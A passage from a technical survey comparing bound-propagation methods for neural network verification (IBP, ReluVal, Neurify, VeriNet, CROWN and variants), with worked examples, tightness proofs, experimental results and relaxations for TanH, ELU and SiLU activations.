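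IBP gives pre-activation bounds of [−5, 7] for p₁, [−10, 18] for p₂, [−36, 28] for q₁ and [0, 32] for q₂. Computing the lower bound of the output then takes four steps.

1. The weight on ReLU(q₁) is −2, so the output is smallest when this neuron is largest, and a sound lower bound needs the neuron's upper line, 0.4375q₁ + 15.75. The neuron q₂ is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The output is at least −0.875q₁ + q₂ − 31.5.
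2. Replacing q₁ and q₂ with their formulas gives −1.5r₁ + 2.75r₂ − 31.5.
3. The accumulated weight on r₁ is negative, so r₁ also gets its upper line, 7(p₁ + 5)/12. The weight on r₂ is positive, so r₂ gets its lower line. Marzari and colleagues use the constant 0 for every lower line to keep the example simple. The result is −0.875p₁ − 35.875.
4. Replacing p₁ with its formula gives −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875. On the input box, this is smallest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where it equals −42.

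IBP's lower bound for the same output is −56, and the true minimum is −33. For an upper bound, CROWN swaps the lines, using upper lines for positive weights and lower lines for negative ones. In this example, the upper bound is 24.3, compared with 32 from IBP and a true maximum of 18.89.

In matrix form, each step turns the row of accumulated weights A into ADW, where W is the layer's weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of slopes chosen according to the signs in A. The intercepts of the lines and the biases are added to a running constant c. At the inputs, the result is a linear function a·x + c. Its extremes on the box are its value at the midpoint plus or minus the radius, as in ReluVal's concretisation. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general formula that also covers other limits on the input change, such as a limit on its Euclidean length. None of these calculations needs a solver.

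CROWN needs pre-activation bounds for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. Zhang and colleagues compute them with the same procedure, treating each hidden layer in turn as the output, so a deeper network needs more backward passes. Taking these bounds from IBP, as Marzari and colleagues do, saves time but usually makes the relaxations looser.

### The choice of lower slope

Any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so CROWN can use a different slope for each neuron. Zhang and colleagues choose the one that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. That area is

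al²/2 + (1 − a)u²/2,

which changes at a constant rate as a changes, so its minimum is always at a = 0 or a = 1. The adaptive slope is 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise. For the neuron with l = −1 and u = 2, the slope is 1 and the area is 1/2, compared with 1 for the parallel line. The worst error, however, grows from 2/3 to 1. CROWN's rule and Neurify's thus minimise different errors of a single neuron, and neither directly minimises the width of the output bounds.

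On the steering network with the changed bias, CROWN finds the exact output range, [11, 24]. The unstable neuron ranges over [−3, 3], so CROWN's rule gives its lower line a slope of 1, making the line x + y − 8. Subtracting this from 2x + 3y gives x + 2y + 8, whose largest value is 24. A slope of 0 would have given an upper bound of 27. The lower bound uses the same upper line as Neurify and is again 11.

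Fast-Lin, published earlier in 2018 by a team overlapping with CROWN's, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l). It is therefore a special case of CROWN, limited to ReLU networks. With equal slopes, the sign of a weight affects only the constant term, so an output's lower and upper bounds share the same coefficients. Fast-Lin can therefore compute both bounds with one set of matrix products, while CROWN has to compute two. On the steering network, Fast-Lin gives [11, 25.5], the same interval as Neurify and VeriNet.

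Zhang and colleagues measured the gain over Fast-Lin by certified radius, the largest input change under which a method can prove that a classifier does not switch to a given wrong class. They found the radius by binary search, since all the hidden bounds change with it. They tested 100 random images per dataset, excluding those the network misclassified, and chose a random wrong class for each. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, CROWN's radius was 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's, depending on how they measured the input change. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 26% larger on every measure. For example, the average radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169 when each input could change separately. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

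A 26% larger radius does not mean 26% narrower output intervals. The search settles near the radius where the proof is about to fail, so the test provides little evidence about wider input boxes. It also concerns the gap between two classes, while Meyer's 2021 comparison measured the width of each output's interval.

On some networks the adaptive slope makes the bounds worse. In the example from Marzari and colleagues, p₂ ranges over [−10, 18], so CROWN's rule would give r₂ a lower line of slope 1 instead of 0. The bound then includes p₂ with a weight of 2.75, although p₂ can fall to −10, where its ReLU outputs 0. With all other numbers unchanged, the lower bound drops from −42 to −66, which is looser than IBP's −56. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.64 gives −56.2.

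The later α-CROWN uses gradient steps, rather than a fixed rule, to adjust each lower slope between 0 and 1 and tighten the final bound. Every slope in that range is sound, so the optimisation can stop at any point and still return a valid bound. In this example, the best slope for r₂ is about 0.08, which raises the lower bound to −40.7.

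## Which method is provably tighter on ReLU networks?

On ReLU networks, ReluVal's bounds always lie within IBP's. For every other pair of the five methods, which one is tighter depends on the network, although VeriNet and CROWN give identical bounds if CROWN uses parallel lines. Four tiny networks show how the order changes. Each has a single input x between −1 and 2 and contains the neuron h₁ = ReLU(x), which is unstable on this range.

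### Two networks worked by hand

Network A has two more hidden neurons, h₂ = ReLU(x + 2) and h₃ = ReLU(x + 3), and its output is 2h₂ − h₃ − h₁. Both extra neurons are always active, so 2h₂ − h₃ equals x + 1 and the output equals x + 1 − ReLU(x). The output rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and then stays at 1, so the true range is [0, 1].

IBP combines the intervals [0, 2] for h₁, [1, 4] for h₂ and [2, 5] for h₃. The other methods keep the expression x + 1 and differ only in how they bound h₁.

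| Method | Bounds on h₁ | Lower bound on the output | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 and 2 | 2·1 − 5 − 2 = −5 | 2·4 − 2 − 0 = 6 |
| ReluVal | 0 and 2 | smallest value of x − 1, which is −2 | largest value of x + 1, which is 3 |
| Neurify and VeriNet | 2x/3 and 2(x + 1)/3 | smallest value of (x + 1)/3, which is 0 | largest value of x/3 + 1, which is 5/3 |
| CROWN, adaptive slope | x and 2(x + 1)/3 | smallest value of (x + 1)/3, which is 0 | 1 |

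The output subtracts h₁, so its upper bound depends on the lower bounding line for h₁. CROWN's rule gives this line a slope of 1. Subtracting the line therefore cancels the x in x + 1, and CROWN finds the exact range.

Network B feeds h₁ into a second hidden layer and outputs ReLU(h₁ + 3) − ReLU(h₁ + 2). Both neurons in the second layer are always active, so the output is always 1. IBP and ReluVal replace h₁ with the interval [0, 2], which gives [3, 5] − [2, 4] = [−1, 3].

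Neurify gives [1/3, 5/3] because it uses different lines for h₁ in the two neurons. VeriNet and CROWN get exactly 1, as they did in the previous section's version of this network, where x was between −1 and 1.

### Why ReluVal's bounds lie within IBP's

Wang and colleagues state this result in the ReluVal paper, with a brief argument that IBP is a version of ReluVal that keeps no expressions. A full proof starts at the inputs, where both methods have the same intervals, and proceeds layer by layer. It shows that, for every neuron, the minimum of ReluVal's lower expression is at least IBP's lower bound, and the maximum of its upper expression is at most IBP's upper bound.

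Suppose the claim holds for one layer. To find a lower bound on a weighted sum of that layer's neurons, ReluVal adds up the expressions, then finds the smallest value of the total. IBP finds the smallest value of each term separately and adds those up. The smallest value of a sum is never less than the sum of the smallest values, because every term in the sum must be evaluated at the same input. ReluVal's lower bound is therefore at least as high as IBP's, and by the same reasoning its upper bound is no higher.

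Next comes the ReLU. If IBP's pre-activation bounds are ℓ and u, it returns max(0, ℓ) and max(0, u). ReluVal has three cases:

- If the neuron is always active, ReluVal keeps its expressions. The lower one is never negative and never below ℓ, so it is never below max(0, ℓ). The upper one never exceeds u.
- If the neuron is never active, ReluVal returns 0 for both bounds. The true pre-activation is never positive, so ℓ can't be positive either, and IBP's lower bound is also 0.
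- If the neuron is undecided, ReluVal's lower expression is negative somewhere. IBP's ℓ is at least as low, so both methods return 0 as the lower bound. ReluVal either keeps its upper expression or replaces it with that expression's largest value, and neither exceeds u.

The claim therefore holds for the next layer too, and so on up to the output. The proof also covers the simpler version of ReluVal in the Neurify paper, because replacing an expression with its largest value doesn't change that value. The two intervals can be equal, as they are on Network B. The proof doesn't extend to Neurify, whose lower line can be negative where IBP's bound is 0.

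### VeriNet and CROWN with parallel lines

Suppose VeriNet and CROWN both use the parallel relaxation. An unstable neuron with pre-activation z between l and u then outputs az + e, where the slope a is u/(u − l) and the error e lies between 0 and g = −lu/(u − l). Substituting this for every unstable neuron turns the network's output into

c·x + d + p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ.

The number pⱼ is the total weight with which neuron j's error reaches the output. The maximum of this formula is the maximum of c·x + d over the input box, plus the sum of pⱼgⱼ over all positive pⱼ.

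VeriNet works forward through the network. The output's row of its error matrix ends up with the entries pⱼgⱼ, and VeriNet adds the positive ones to the upper bound. CROWN works backward. When it reaches neuron j, the accumulated weight on that neuron is pⱼ. If pⱼ is positive, CROWN uses the upper line az + g, which adds pⱼgⱼ to the bound. If pⱼ is negative, it uses the lower line az, which adds nothing. Both lines have slope a, so this choice does not change the weights on earlier neurons. The two methods therefore compute the same upper bound, and the same argument with the signs swapped shows that their lower bounds are equal too.

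The argument assumes that both methods start from the same l and u for each neuron. They do in the first hidden layer, where the bounds are exact. Both methods therefore use the same lines there and get the same bounds on the second layer, and so on through the later layers.

This holds in VeriNet's worked example, ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) with h = ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 1]. Backward substitution with VeriNet's slopes gives the output a lower bound of h/3 and an upper bound of h/3 + 2/3. Replacing h with its own linear bounds then gives [−1/6, 1], the same interval as VeriNet's. The equivalence would also explain why VeriNet and CROWN have identical scores on ReLU networks in Meyer's comparison, if Meyer's version of CROWN used parallel lines.

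Neurify also uses parallel lines, but it carries two expressions forward for each neuron. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo et al., 2021) studies a similar forward method, linear bound propagation (LBP), and proves that backward substitution is never looser than LBP if both use the same lines and no line slopes downward.

The reason is easiest to see for a neuron with lower expression L and upper expression U that reaches the output along two paths, with weights 3 and −2. For a lower bound, the forward method computes 3L − 2U, while backward substitution adds the weights first and gets L. The forward result is lower by 2(U − L), which is never negative. In Network B the two weights are 1 and −1, so they cancel and backward substitution loses no precision.

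This proof does not put VeriNet ahead of Neurify on every network, because Neurify draws separate lines for its lower and upper expressions.

### Where intervals beat straight lines

Network C outputs h₁, and Network D applies ReLU again to output ReLU(h₁). The second ReLU changes nothing because h₁ is never negative, so the true range of both networks is [0, 2].

| Method | Network C | Network D |
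|---|---|---|
| IBP and ReluVal | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Neurify | [−2/3, 2] | [−4/9, 2] |
| VeriNet | [−2/3, 2] | [−1/2, 2] |
| CROWN, adaptive slope | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] |

On Network C, the sloping lower lines fall below 0 at x = −1, where the constant 0 that IBP and ReluVal use is exact. Liu and colleagues also note in their survey that Neurify's bounds on a neuron are not always a subset of ReluVal's.

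On Network D, Neurify is tighter than VeriNet. Neurify's lower expression for h₁ is 2x/3, which ranges from −2/3 to 4/3, so its relaxation of the second ReLU multiplies the expression by 2/3 and gives 4x/9. VeriNet uses the neuron's overall bounds, −2/3 and 2, which give a slope of 3/4 and the expression x/2. This has a lower minimum than 4x/9.

The verifier can fix this by also running IBP and keeping the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. This intersection is sound because each interval contains every reachable output. Combining CROWN with IBP in this way gives the exact range on all four networks with little extra computation.

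The verifier has to intersect the output bounds, because intersecting only the hidden bounds can make the result worse. In Network D, IBP shows that h₁ is never negative, so the second ReLU is always active. VeriNet would then leave the expression 2x/3 unchanged instead of multiplying it by 3/4, and its lower bound on the output would drop from −1/2 to −2/3.

### When CROWN is never looser than IBP

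Lyu and colleagues also prove that CROWN is always at least as tight as IBP "when choosing appropriate bounding lines". Network C does not contradict this, because their proof uses a lower line with a slope of zero for unstable ReLUs, which they call the "tight strategy". The other lines are the same as in ordinary CROWN.

*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* gives the full proof in two parts. The first shows that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are flat. With all slopes at zero, the weights on earlier layers become zero after one backward step, leaving exactly IBP's formula. The second shows that replacing lines with tighter ones can't loosen the final bounds. A lower line counts as tighter only if it is at least as high as the line it replaces over the neuron's whole interval, and an upper line only if it is at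 least as low.

The result depends on three conditions:

- The activation function never decreases.
- Each of CROWN's lines is at least as tight as IBP's flat line over the neuron's whole interval.
- The looser set of lines is consistent with the hidden bounds. Bounding each hidden neuron with these lines must give an interval no wider than the one used to draw them.

Network C breaks the second condition. At x = −1, the parallel line and the adaptive line both lie below IBP's constant 0.

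Network D shows why the third condition is necessary. If IBP supplies the interval [0, 2] for h₁, the exact line z for the second ReLU is tighter than 3z/4 over that interval but gives a looser output bound. This happens because VeriNet's lines for h₁ allow values down to −2/3, outside the interval. IBP's flat lines always meet the condition because they reproduce IBP's own hidden bounds.

With zero slopes, CROWN gives [0, 2] on Networks C and D and exactly 1 on Network B. On Network A it gives [0, 3], which lies within IBP's [−5, 6] but is looser than the adaptive slope's [0, 1]. Using zero slopes to get the guarantee can therefore loosen the bounds. On a normally trained handwritten-digit network, Lyu and colleagues found that the adaptive slope usually gave tighter bounds than a zero slope.

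CROWN's adaptive rule sets the slope to zero when a neuron's interval extends further below zero than above it. If every unstable neuron in a network has such an interval, the guarantee also covers the adaptive rule. The guarantee does not cover the example from Marzari and colleagues in the previous section, where a slope of 1 for one neuron made CROWN's lower bound looser than IBP's.

The theorem also covers variants of CROWN that need less computation. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which takes the hidden-layer bounds from IBP and uses backward substitution only for the output. CROWN-LBP does the same with hidden-layer bounds from LBP. With zero slopes, CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP, which is at least as tight as both LBP and CROWN-IBP. Those two are in turn at least as tight as IBP. The theorem does not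 rank LBP against CROWN-IBP.

### When IBP is exact or nearly exact

IBP is exact on any ReLU network whose weights are all zero or positive. In such a network, increasing an input never decreases a neuron's value, so all the neurons reach their smallest values at the same corner of the input box, where every input is smallest. IBP assumes that hidden neurons can reach their extremes together, which is true here. Networks C and D have only zero or positive weights, so no sound method can give tighter bounds than IBP on them.

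The steering network becomes another example if its output adds the two hidden neurons instead of subtracting one from the other. IBP then adds [11, 27] and [5, 11] to get [16, 38], the exact range of 3x + 4y on the original input box.

IBP's bounds can be loose even when the output rises with every input, as it does in the original steering network, whose output is x + 2y. Negative weights don't loosen these bounds if every input and neuron can be labelled "plus" or "minus" so that positive weights join equal labels and negative weights join opposite ones. The steering network can't be labelled this way, because x pushes the output up through one hidden neuron and down through the other.

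Trained networks rarely have such a regular sign pattern, but training with IBP can make IBP's bounds nearly as tight as those of methods that need more computation. To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a large convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with IBP for pixel changes of up to 8.8/255, then evaluated it at 8/255. The table gives the share of images that each method could not prove safe and the average lower bound on the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the others.

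| Method | Not proved safe, adaptive slope | Margin bound, adaptive slope | Not proved safe, zero slope | Margin bound, zero slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (uses no slopes) | 70.10% | 2.1252 | 70.10% | 2.1252 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | −12.016 | 70.01% | 2.1520 |
| LBP | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.1278 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | −151,630 | 69.98% | 2.1521 |

With the adaptive slope, the methods that need more computation did much worse than IBP. Lyu and colleagues explain that training with IBP adjusts the weights to suit flat lines, so a verifier should use flat lines or tighter ones. With zero slopes, the other methods beat IBP, consistent with the theorem, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are for variants of CROWN. The full method needed more than the graphics card's 12 GB of memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

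The gains were small because most neurons were never active. All the methods return exactly 0 for these neurons, so better bounding lines make no difference. To test this explanation, Lyu and colleagues replaced each ReLU in the trained network with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to 0. The gap between IBP and the other methods grew with the slope, and at a slope of 0.01 LBP was already much tighter than IBP.

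Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons in an ordinarily trained network were unstable, which leaves far more room for better lines. However, they counted unstable neurons using IBP's bounds, and wide bounds make some stable neurons look unstable. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 634 unstable neurons with IBP's bounds on a set of digit-recognition problems, 302 with CROWN's bounds, and 102 with bounds from mixed-integer programming, which can treat the two cases of a ReLU exactly.

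### The limit on bounding neurons one at a time

Choosing better lines can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies methods that replace each activation function with a convex region around its graph. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle from the previous section. A linear program that uses this triangle for every neuron, and computes the hidden bounds the same way, gives the tightest bounds of any method in this class.

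IBP is in the class because its rectangle contains the triangle, as does the region between the two lines that CROWN and VeriNet use, so they are in the class too. Salman and colleagues also prove that a second family of verifiers, which solve the dual of the optimisation problem, has the same limit.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" measures how much precision is lost by relaxing each ReLU separately, using experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. One normally trained network for handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack caused errors on 20.37% of the test images. The best linear program could not rule out errors on 65.70% of the images, and a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which uses one lower line per neuron as CROWN does, could not rule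 them out on 75.85%. An exact solver with a time limit of an hour put the true figure between 20.43% and 48.67%, so at least 17 percentage points of the linear program's 65.70% came from the relaxation.

The gap was much smaller on a network of the same size trained with a linear relaxation. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the true error was 14.45%, compared with 17.24% from the linear program and 18.32% from the fast method.

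Zhao and colleagues measured the average width of pre-activation bounds, rather than output bounds, on 85 problems from the verification competition's library. The average was 2,028 for IBP, 96 for CROWN, 54 for α-CROWN and 12 for their mixed-integer method. CROWN was thus about 21 times as tight as IBP on these networks, although neither method is always tighter than the other. Zhao and colleagues state that α-CROWN can match the limit found by Salman and colleagues. If it came close to doing so here, most of the gap between α-CROWN's 54 and the mixed-integer method's 12 comes from relaxing neurons one at a time.

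Salman and colleagues also place Neurify under the limit, because its lines are parallel. This is right if Neurify draws both lines over the neuron's overall bounds, but the separate rules in its paper can sometimes give tighter bounds than the limit allows. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let s = x + 1, h = ReLU(x) and k = ReLU(4h − s). The network outputs k − s, whose true maximum is 0.

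Neurify bounds h above by s/2, so its upper expression for 4h − s is s. Because s is never negative, Neurify keeps it as the upper expression for k, and its upper bound on the output is s − s = 0. The linear program gives a looser upper bound of 2/3. The value 4h − s ranges over [−1, 2], so the triangle's upper edge lets k reach 2/3 when 4h − s is 0, which happens at x = −1, where s is also 0. Neurify is tighter than the linear program here because it bounds k directly in terms of the input, while the triangle relates k only to its pre-activation, 4h − s.

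*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit more systematically. It still handles one neuron at a time, but relaxes the ReLU together with its weighted-sum input, which gives a smaller region than the triangle. In its experiments, a fast algorithm built on this relaxation verified more cases than the best possible method within the original limit. Neurify and VeriNet also get past the limit when they split neurons.

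## How are TanH, ELU and SiLU bounded?

A ReLU needs a relaxation only when it is unstable. TanH, sigmoid and SiLU are curved everywhere and ELU is curved below zero, so nearly every neuron needs one. The best bounding lines depend on which part of the curve the pre-activation interval covers. IBP doesn't need these lines, but VeriNet and CROWN carry them through the network as they do for ReLU.

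### TanH and sigmoid

A chord joins the two ends of the graph over an interval. A tangent touches the graph at one point and has the same slope there. Left of zero, TanH and sigmoid bend upward, so the chord lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it. Right of zero they bend downward, so the chord lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. If an interval straddles zero, the curve bends both ways and the chord may cross it. For such intervals, the CROWN paper by Zhang and colleagues uses a line that passes through one end of the graph and touches the curve on the other side of zero.

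| Pre-activation interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | chord | any tangent |
| Positive | any tangent | chord |
| Straddles zero | through the left end, touching the curve right of zero | through the right end, touching the curve left of zero |

CROWN finds the touching point by binary search. If the point falls outside the interval, the chord is sound and CROWN uses that instead.

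If a TanH neuron's pre-activation z lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between −0.762 and 0.995. CROWN's upper bound is the line 0.816z + 0.055, which passes through the curve's left endpoint and is tangent to the curve at z = 0.458. Its lower bound is the line 0.439z − 0.323, which is tangent to the curve at z = −0.970 and passes through its right endpoint.

The upper line reaches 2.50 at z = 3, although TanH never exceeds 1. IBP's constant upper bound of 0.995 is tighter from z = 1.15 onward. The theorem that CROWN is never looser than IBP therefore does not apply to these lines.

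VeriNet chooses the line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve, according to *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The area under a straight line is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best upper line is the one lowest at the midpoint. On a positive interval, that is the tangent at the midpoint, since no sound upper line can pass below the curve there. On an interval that straddles zero, it is the midpoint tangent if the midpoint lies to the right of CROWN's touching point, and CROWN's line otherwise.

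In the example the midpoint is 1, well to the right of 0.458, so the smallest-area rule gives the upper line 0.420z + 0.342.

| | z = −1 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanH | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| CROWN's upper line | −0.76 | 0.87 | 2.50 |
| Smallest-area upper line | −0.08 | 0.76 | 1.60 |

The smallest-area line reduces the area above the curve from 1.61 to 1.17, but it doesn't match the curve exactly at the left end. It also suits VeriNet's error matrix, which works best with parallel lines. Both rules give the same lower line here. The gap between that line and the smallest-area upper line varies only from 0.61 to 0.68, so storing the largest gap would add little slack. With CROWN's upper line, the gap grows from nearly zero to 1.51.

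These rules take work to program. Meyer counts several hundred lines of code in VeriNet for finding the best lines for S-shaped functions.

### Tighter lines can give looser output bounds

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested VeriNet, DeepCert and an older tool, RobustVerifier, on 20 sigmoid networks for recognising digits, clothing and small photographs. For each network, they averaged the certified radius over 100 random images. DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to the chord on intervals where the sigmoid curve bends one way.

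VeriNet had the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7. The two never differed by more than about 3%, and on 14 networks they differed by a single unit in the last printed digit. RobustVerifier trailed on all 20, by between under 1% and 22%. So the choice of lines can matter, though it made little difference between VeriNet and DeepCert. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues traced the intervals through two of the networks, the tool with the larger radius also had mostly tighter intervals in the later hidden layers.

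They show the cause in a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Two sigmoid neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2]. The task is to prove that the output stays positive. Their published bounds match, up to rounding, the output 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), where σ is the sigmoid. The true range of this output is [0.334, 5.666].

| Lines | Slope | Output bounds |
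|---|---|---|
| Smallest area, for both neurons | 0.204 | [−0.079, 6.073] |
| Tangents at the ends of the interval, for both neurons | 0.105 | [0.177, 5.817] |
| Best combination | one of each | [0.307, 5.693] |

The property can be proved with the end tangents but not with the smallest-area lines, even though the end tangents are about six times as far apart. The output is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the first neuron's pre-activation is −2 and the second's is 0. The first neuron has a weight of 7, so its lower line needs to be accurate at −2. The end tangent equals the sigmoid there, at 0.119, while the smallest-area line is at 0.065. The second neuron's upper line needs to be accurate at 0, where the smallest-area line is better, so the best combination uses the end tangent for the first neuron's lower line and the smallest-area line for the second neuron's upper line.

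CROWN's rule gives the same lines as the smallest-area rule on this symmetric interval, so CROWN fails here too. Even IBP does slightly better, with [−0.046, 6.046].

For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang, Wu and colleagues search for the best lines by gradient descent. For deeper networks, they use lines that are exact at the ends of each neuron's range. They prove that these lines are the best possible if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights share one sign. In cases where the proof applies, they report certified radii up to 251.28% larger than rival tools'. However, as with ReLU, IBP is already exact for each output of a network with such weights, so a verifier would not need lines there. The comparison still shows how much precision the rival tools' lines lose on these networks.

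Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, tune the slope of each line, as α-CROWN does for ReLU. They derive a formula that turns a slope a into a sound line. The sigmoid has slope a at two points,

z = ± arcosh(1/(2a) − 1),

and the tangent at the positive point is an upper line, while the tangent at the negative point is a lower one. In the network above, an upper line on [−2, 2] can have any slope from 0.105 to 0.204. The two fixed rules in the table sit at opposite ends of that range, and gradient steps can choose a different slope for each neuron.

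Their method, α-sig, used IBP to compute its hidden-layer bounds. On random networks with four sigmoid layers and consistently large weights, its output bounds were 0.1% to 1.3% tighter than α-CROWN's when the layers had at least 50 neurons. On smaller networks, they ranged from 33% looser to 28% tighter. In a separate test with smaller weights, α-sig was up to 32% looser on the smallest networks, which Chevalier and colleagues attributed to α-CROWN's better hidden-layer bounds.

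### ELU

ELU is convex, so on every interval the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. Zhang and colleagues mention that CROWN could handle ELU this way but give no formulas. Meyer added ELU to VeriNet and CROWN, using the chord as the upper bound and the tangent at the interval's midpoint as the lower bound.

By the same argument as for TanH, the midpoint tangent leaves the smallest area between the line and the curve, but on a wide interval it can fall far below ELU at the left end. If z ranges over [−10, 10], the midpoint is 0, where ELU has value 0 and slope 1, so the lower line is z. This line reaches −10 at the left end, although ELU never falls below −1. IBP's lower bound for the same neuron is −0.99995.

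Other tangents fail in different places. The chord is 0.55z + 4.5, and the tangent parallel to it is 0.55z − 0.12.

| Lower line | Value at z = −10 | Value at z = 10 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint tangent, z | −10 | 10 | 9 |
| Parallel tangent, 0.55z − 0.12 | −5.62 | 5.38 | 4.62 |
| Constant −1 | −1 | −1 | 11 |
| ELU | −0.99995 | 10 | |

The midpoint tangent is exact for every positive z, which helps if the output depends mainly on large values of this neuron, but it hurts when the output is lowest at the negative end. It may also be a poor match for VeriNet's error matrix. The gap between the chord and the midpoint tangent is 9 at the left end and 0 at the right, so the single stored error would have to be 9, compared with 4.62 for the parallel tangent.

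Very negative intervals cause a numerical problem for ELU when each line is written as a(z + b), where a is the slope, as in CROWN's paper. ELU is almost flat at −1 there, and a horizontal line at −1 can't be written this way because a = 0 makes the whole expression zero. When the slope is close to zero, b becomes huge. At z = −20, for example, the tangent has a slope of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so b is about −485 million. Meyer attributes some failed ELU runs to this form. Storing the intercept directly fixes the problem, and a footnote in the CROWN paper recommends doing so when the slope is close to zero. The failures therefore don't mean that backward substitution is incompatible with flat lines.

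### SiLU

Meyer's extension of IBP checks whether the input interval contains z = −1.2785, where SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.278. If it does, the lower bound is −0.278. Otherwise, the lower bound is the smaller of SiLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The upper bound is always the larger of those two values, because SiLU has no local maximum. For z in [−4, −1], the end values are −0.072 and −0.269, so IBP gives [−0.278, −0.072].

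A linear relaxation is harder because SiLU bends upward between about −2.4 and 2.4 and downward outside that range. An interval can therefore contain two changes of bend, where TanH has at most one. The lines may also have to slope downward. On [−4, −1], the following pair is sound:

upper line = −0.067z − 0.336

lower line = −0.083z − 0.406.

The upper line passes through the right end of the graph and touches the curve near z = −3.6. The lower line passes through the left end and touches the curve near z = −1.88. The coefficients are rounded, so a program would have to move each line slightly outward. The area between these lines is about a seventh of the area between IBP's constants. A tool that allowed only nonnegative slopes could not improve on those constants on this interval.

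A tool can also bound SiLU as the product of z and the sigmoid of z. This avoids a new rule for SiLU but brings back the dependency problem. On [−4, −1], the sigmoid lies in [0.018, 0.269]. Multiplying the two intervals as though they were independent gives [−1.076, −0.018], about five times as wide as the true range. Linear relaxations of the product can remove part of the excess width.

### Does CROWN's theory exclude decreasing functions?

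Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of the bounding lines requires slopes of zero or more, which seems to rule out the lines just given for SiLU. They say this is only "for ease of exposition" and that their theorem extends easily to negative slopes.

The extension works because CROWN chooses between a neuron's upper and lower lines by the sign of the accumulated weight on that neuron, regardless of the lines' slopes. Suppose a SiLU neuron receives z = h − 4, where h is a ReLU output between 0 and 3. Replacing SiLU with its lower line gives −0.072 − 0.083h. The weight on h is now negative, so CROWN uses h's upper line in the next step, just as it would if the minus sign had come from a weight matrix.

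Neurify's forward rule would need a larger change. It applies the lower line to a neuron's lower expression, which is sound only if the line's slope is not negative. If the slope is negative, the rule would have to apply the lower line to the upper expression instead.

Meyer argues that CROWN's generality mostly means it is compatible with other functions, since users must supply the lines for any new function themselves. Meyer adds that in 2021 auto_LiRPA, the software library that implements CROWN, handled only piecewise linear and S-shaped functions. This software limit does not conflict with the theorem, because CROWN could bound a network with SiLU if given sound lines. However, the CROWN paper does not explain how to derive those lines. Meyer did not provide a method for the comparison either, so the SiLU tests included only IBP and mixed monotonicity.

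### Native support then and now

The table shows which functions each tool could bound without user extensions. The first five rows describe the tools as they were in Meyer's comparison, and the last three describe software from 2026.

| Tool | ReLU | Sigmoid and TanH | ELU | SiLU | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as Xiang and colleagues programmed it | yes | yes | yes | no | Meyer |
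| ReluVal and Neurify | yes | no | no | no | Meyer |
| VeriNet | yes | yes | no | no | Meyer |
| CROWN in auto_LiRPA | yes | yes | no | no | Meyer |
| Mixed monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | Meyer |
| α-CROWN in auto_LiRPA | yes | yes | no | yes | Kern and colleagues |
| Luna | yes | sigmoid only | no | no | LeCates and Wu |
| SLiR | yes | yes | yes | yes | Kern and colleagues |

The 2026 entries for α-CROWN and SLiR come from *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026), which introduces SLiR. CROWN's family has thus gained support for SiLU since Meyer's study, but the version that Kern and colleagues tested still lacked support for ELU. Luna can tune the lower slopes of ReLUs but uses fixed lines for sigmoid.

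Meyer's complaint about user-supplied lines still holds for functions that auto_LiRPA does not support. The procedure in its *Custom Operators* guide is to write a class that implements the new function's bounds and then register it with the library. Some functions need no such class because the library can bound them as a combination of simpler operations.

The current auto_LiRPA documentation also lists GenBaB, a refinement method for general nonlinear functions. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) introduced GenBaB and notes that earlier tools such as VeriNet split only relatively simple kinds of function. Splitting helps because a curve bends less over a shorter interval. For example, if a tool splits the TanH interval [−1, 3] at zero, the curve bends in only one direction on each half, so the simple chord and tangent rules apply.

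### One rule for any activation function

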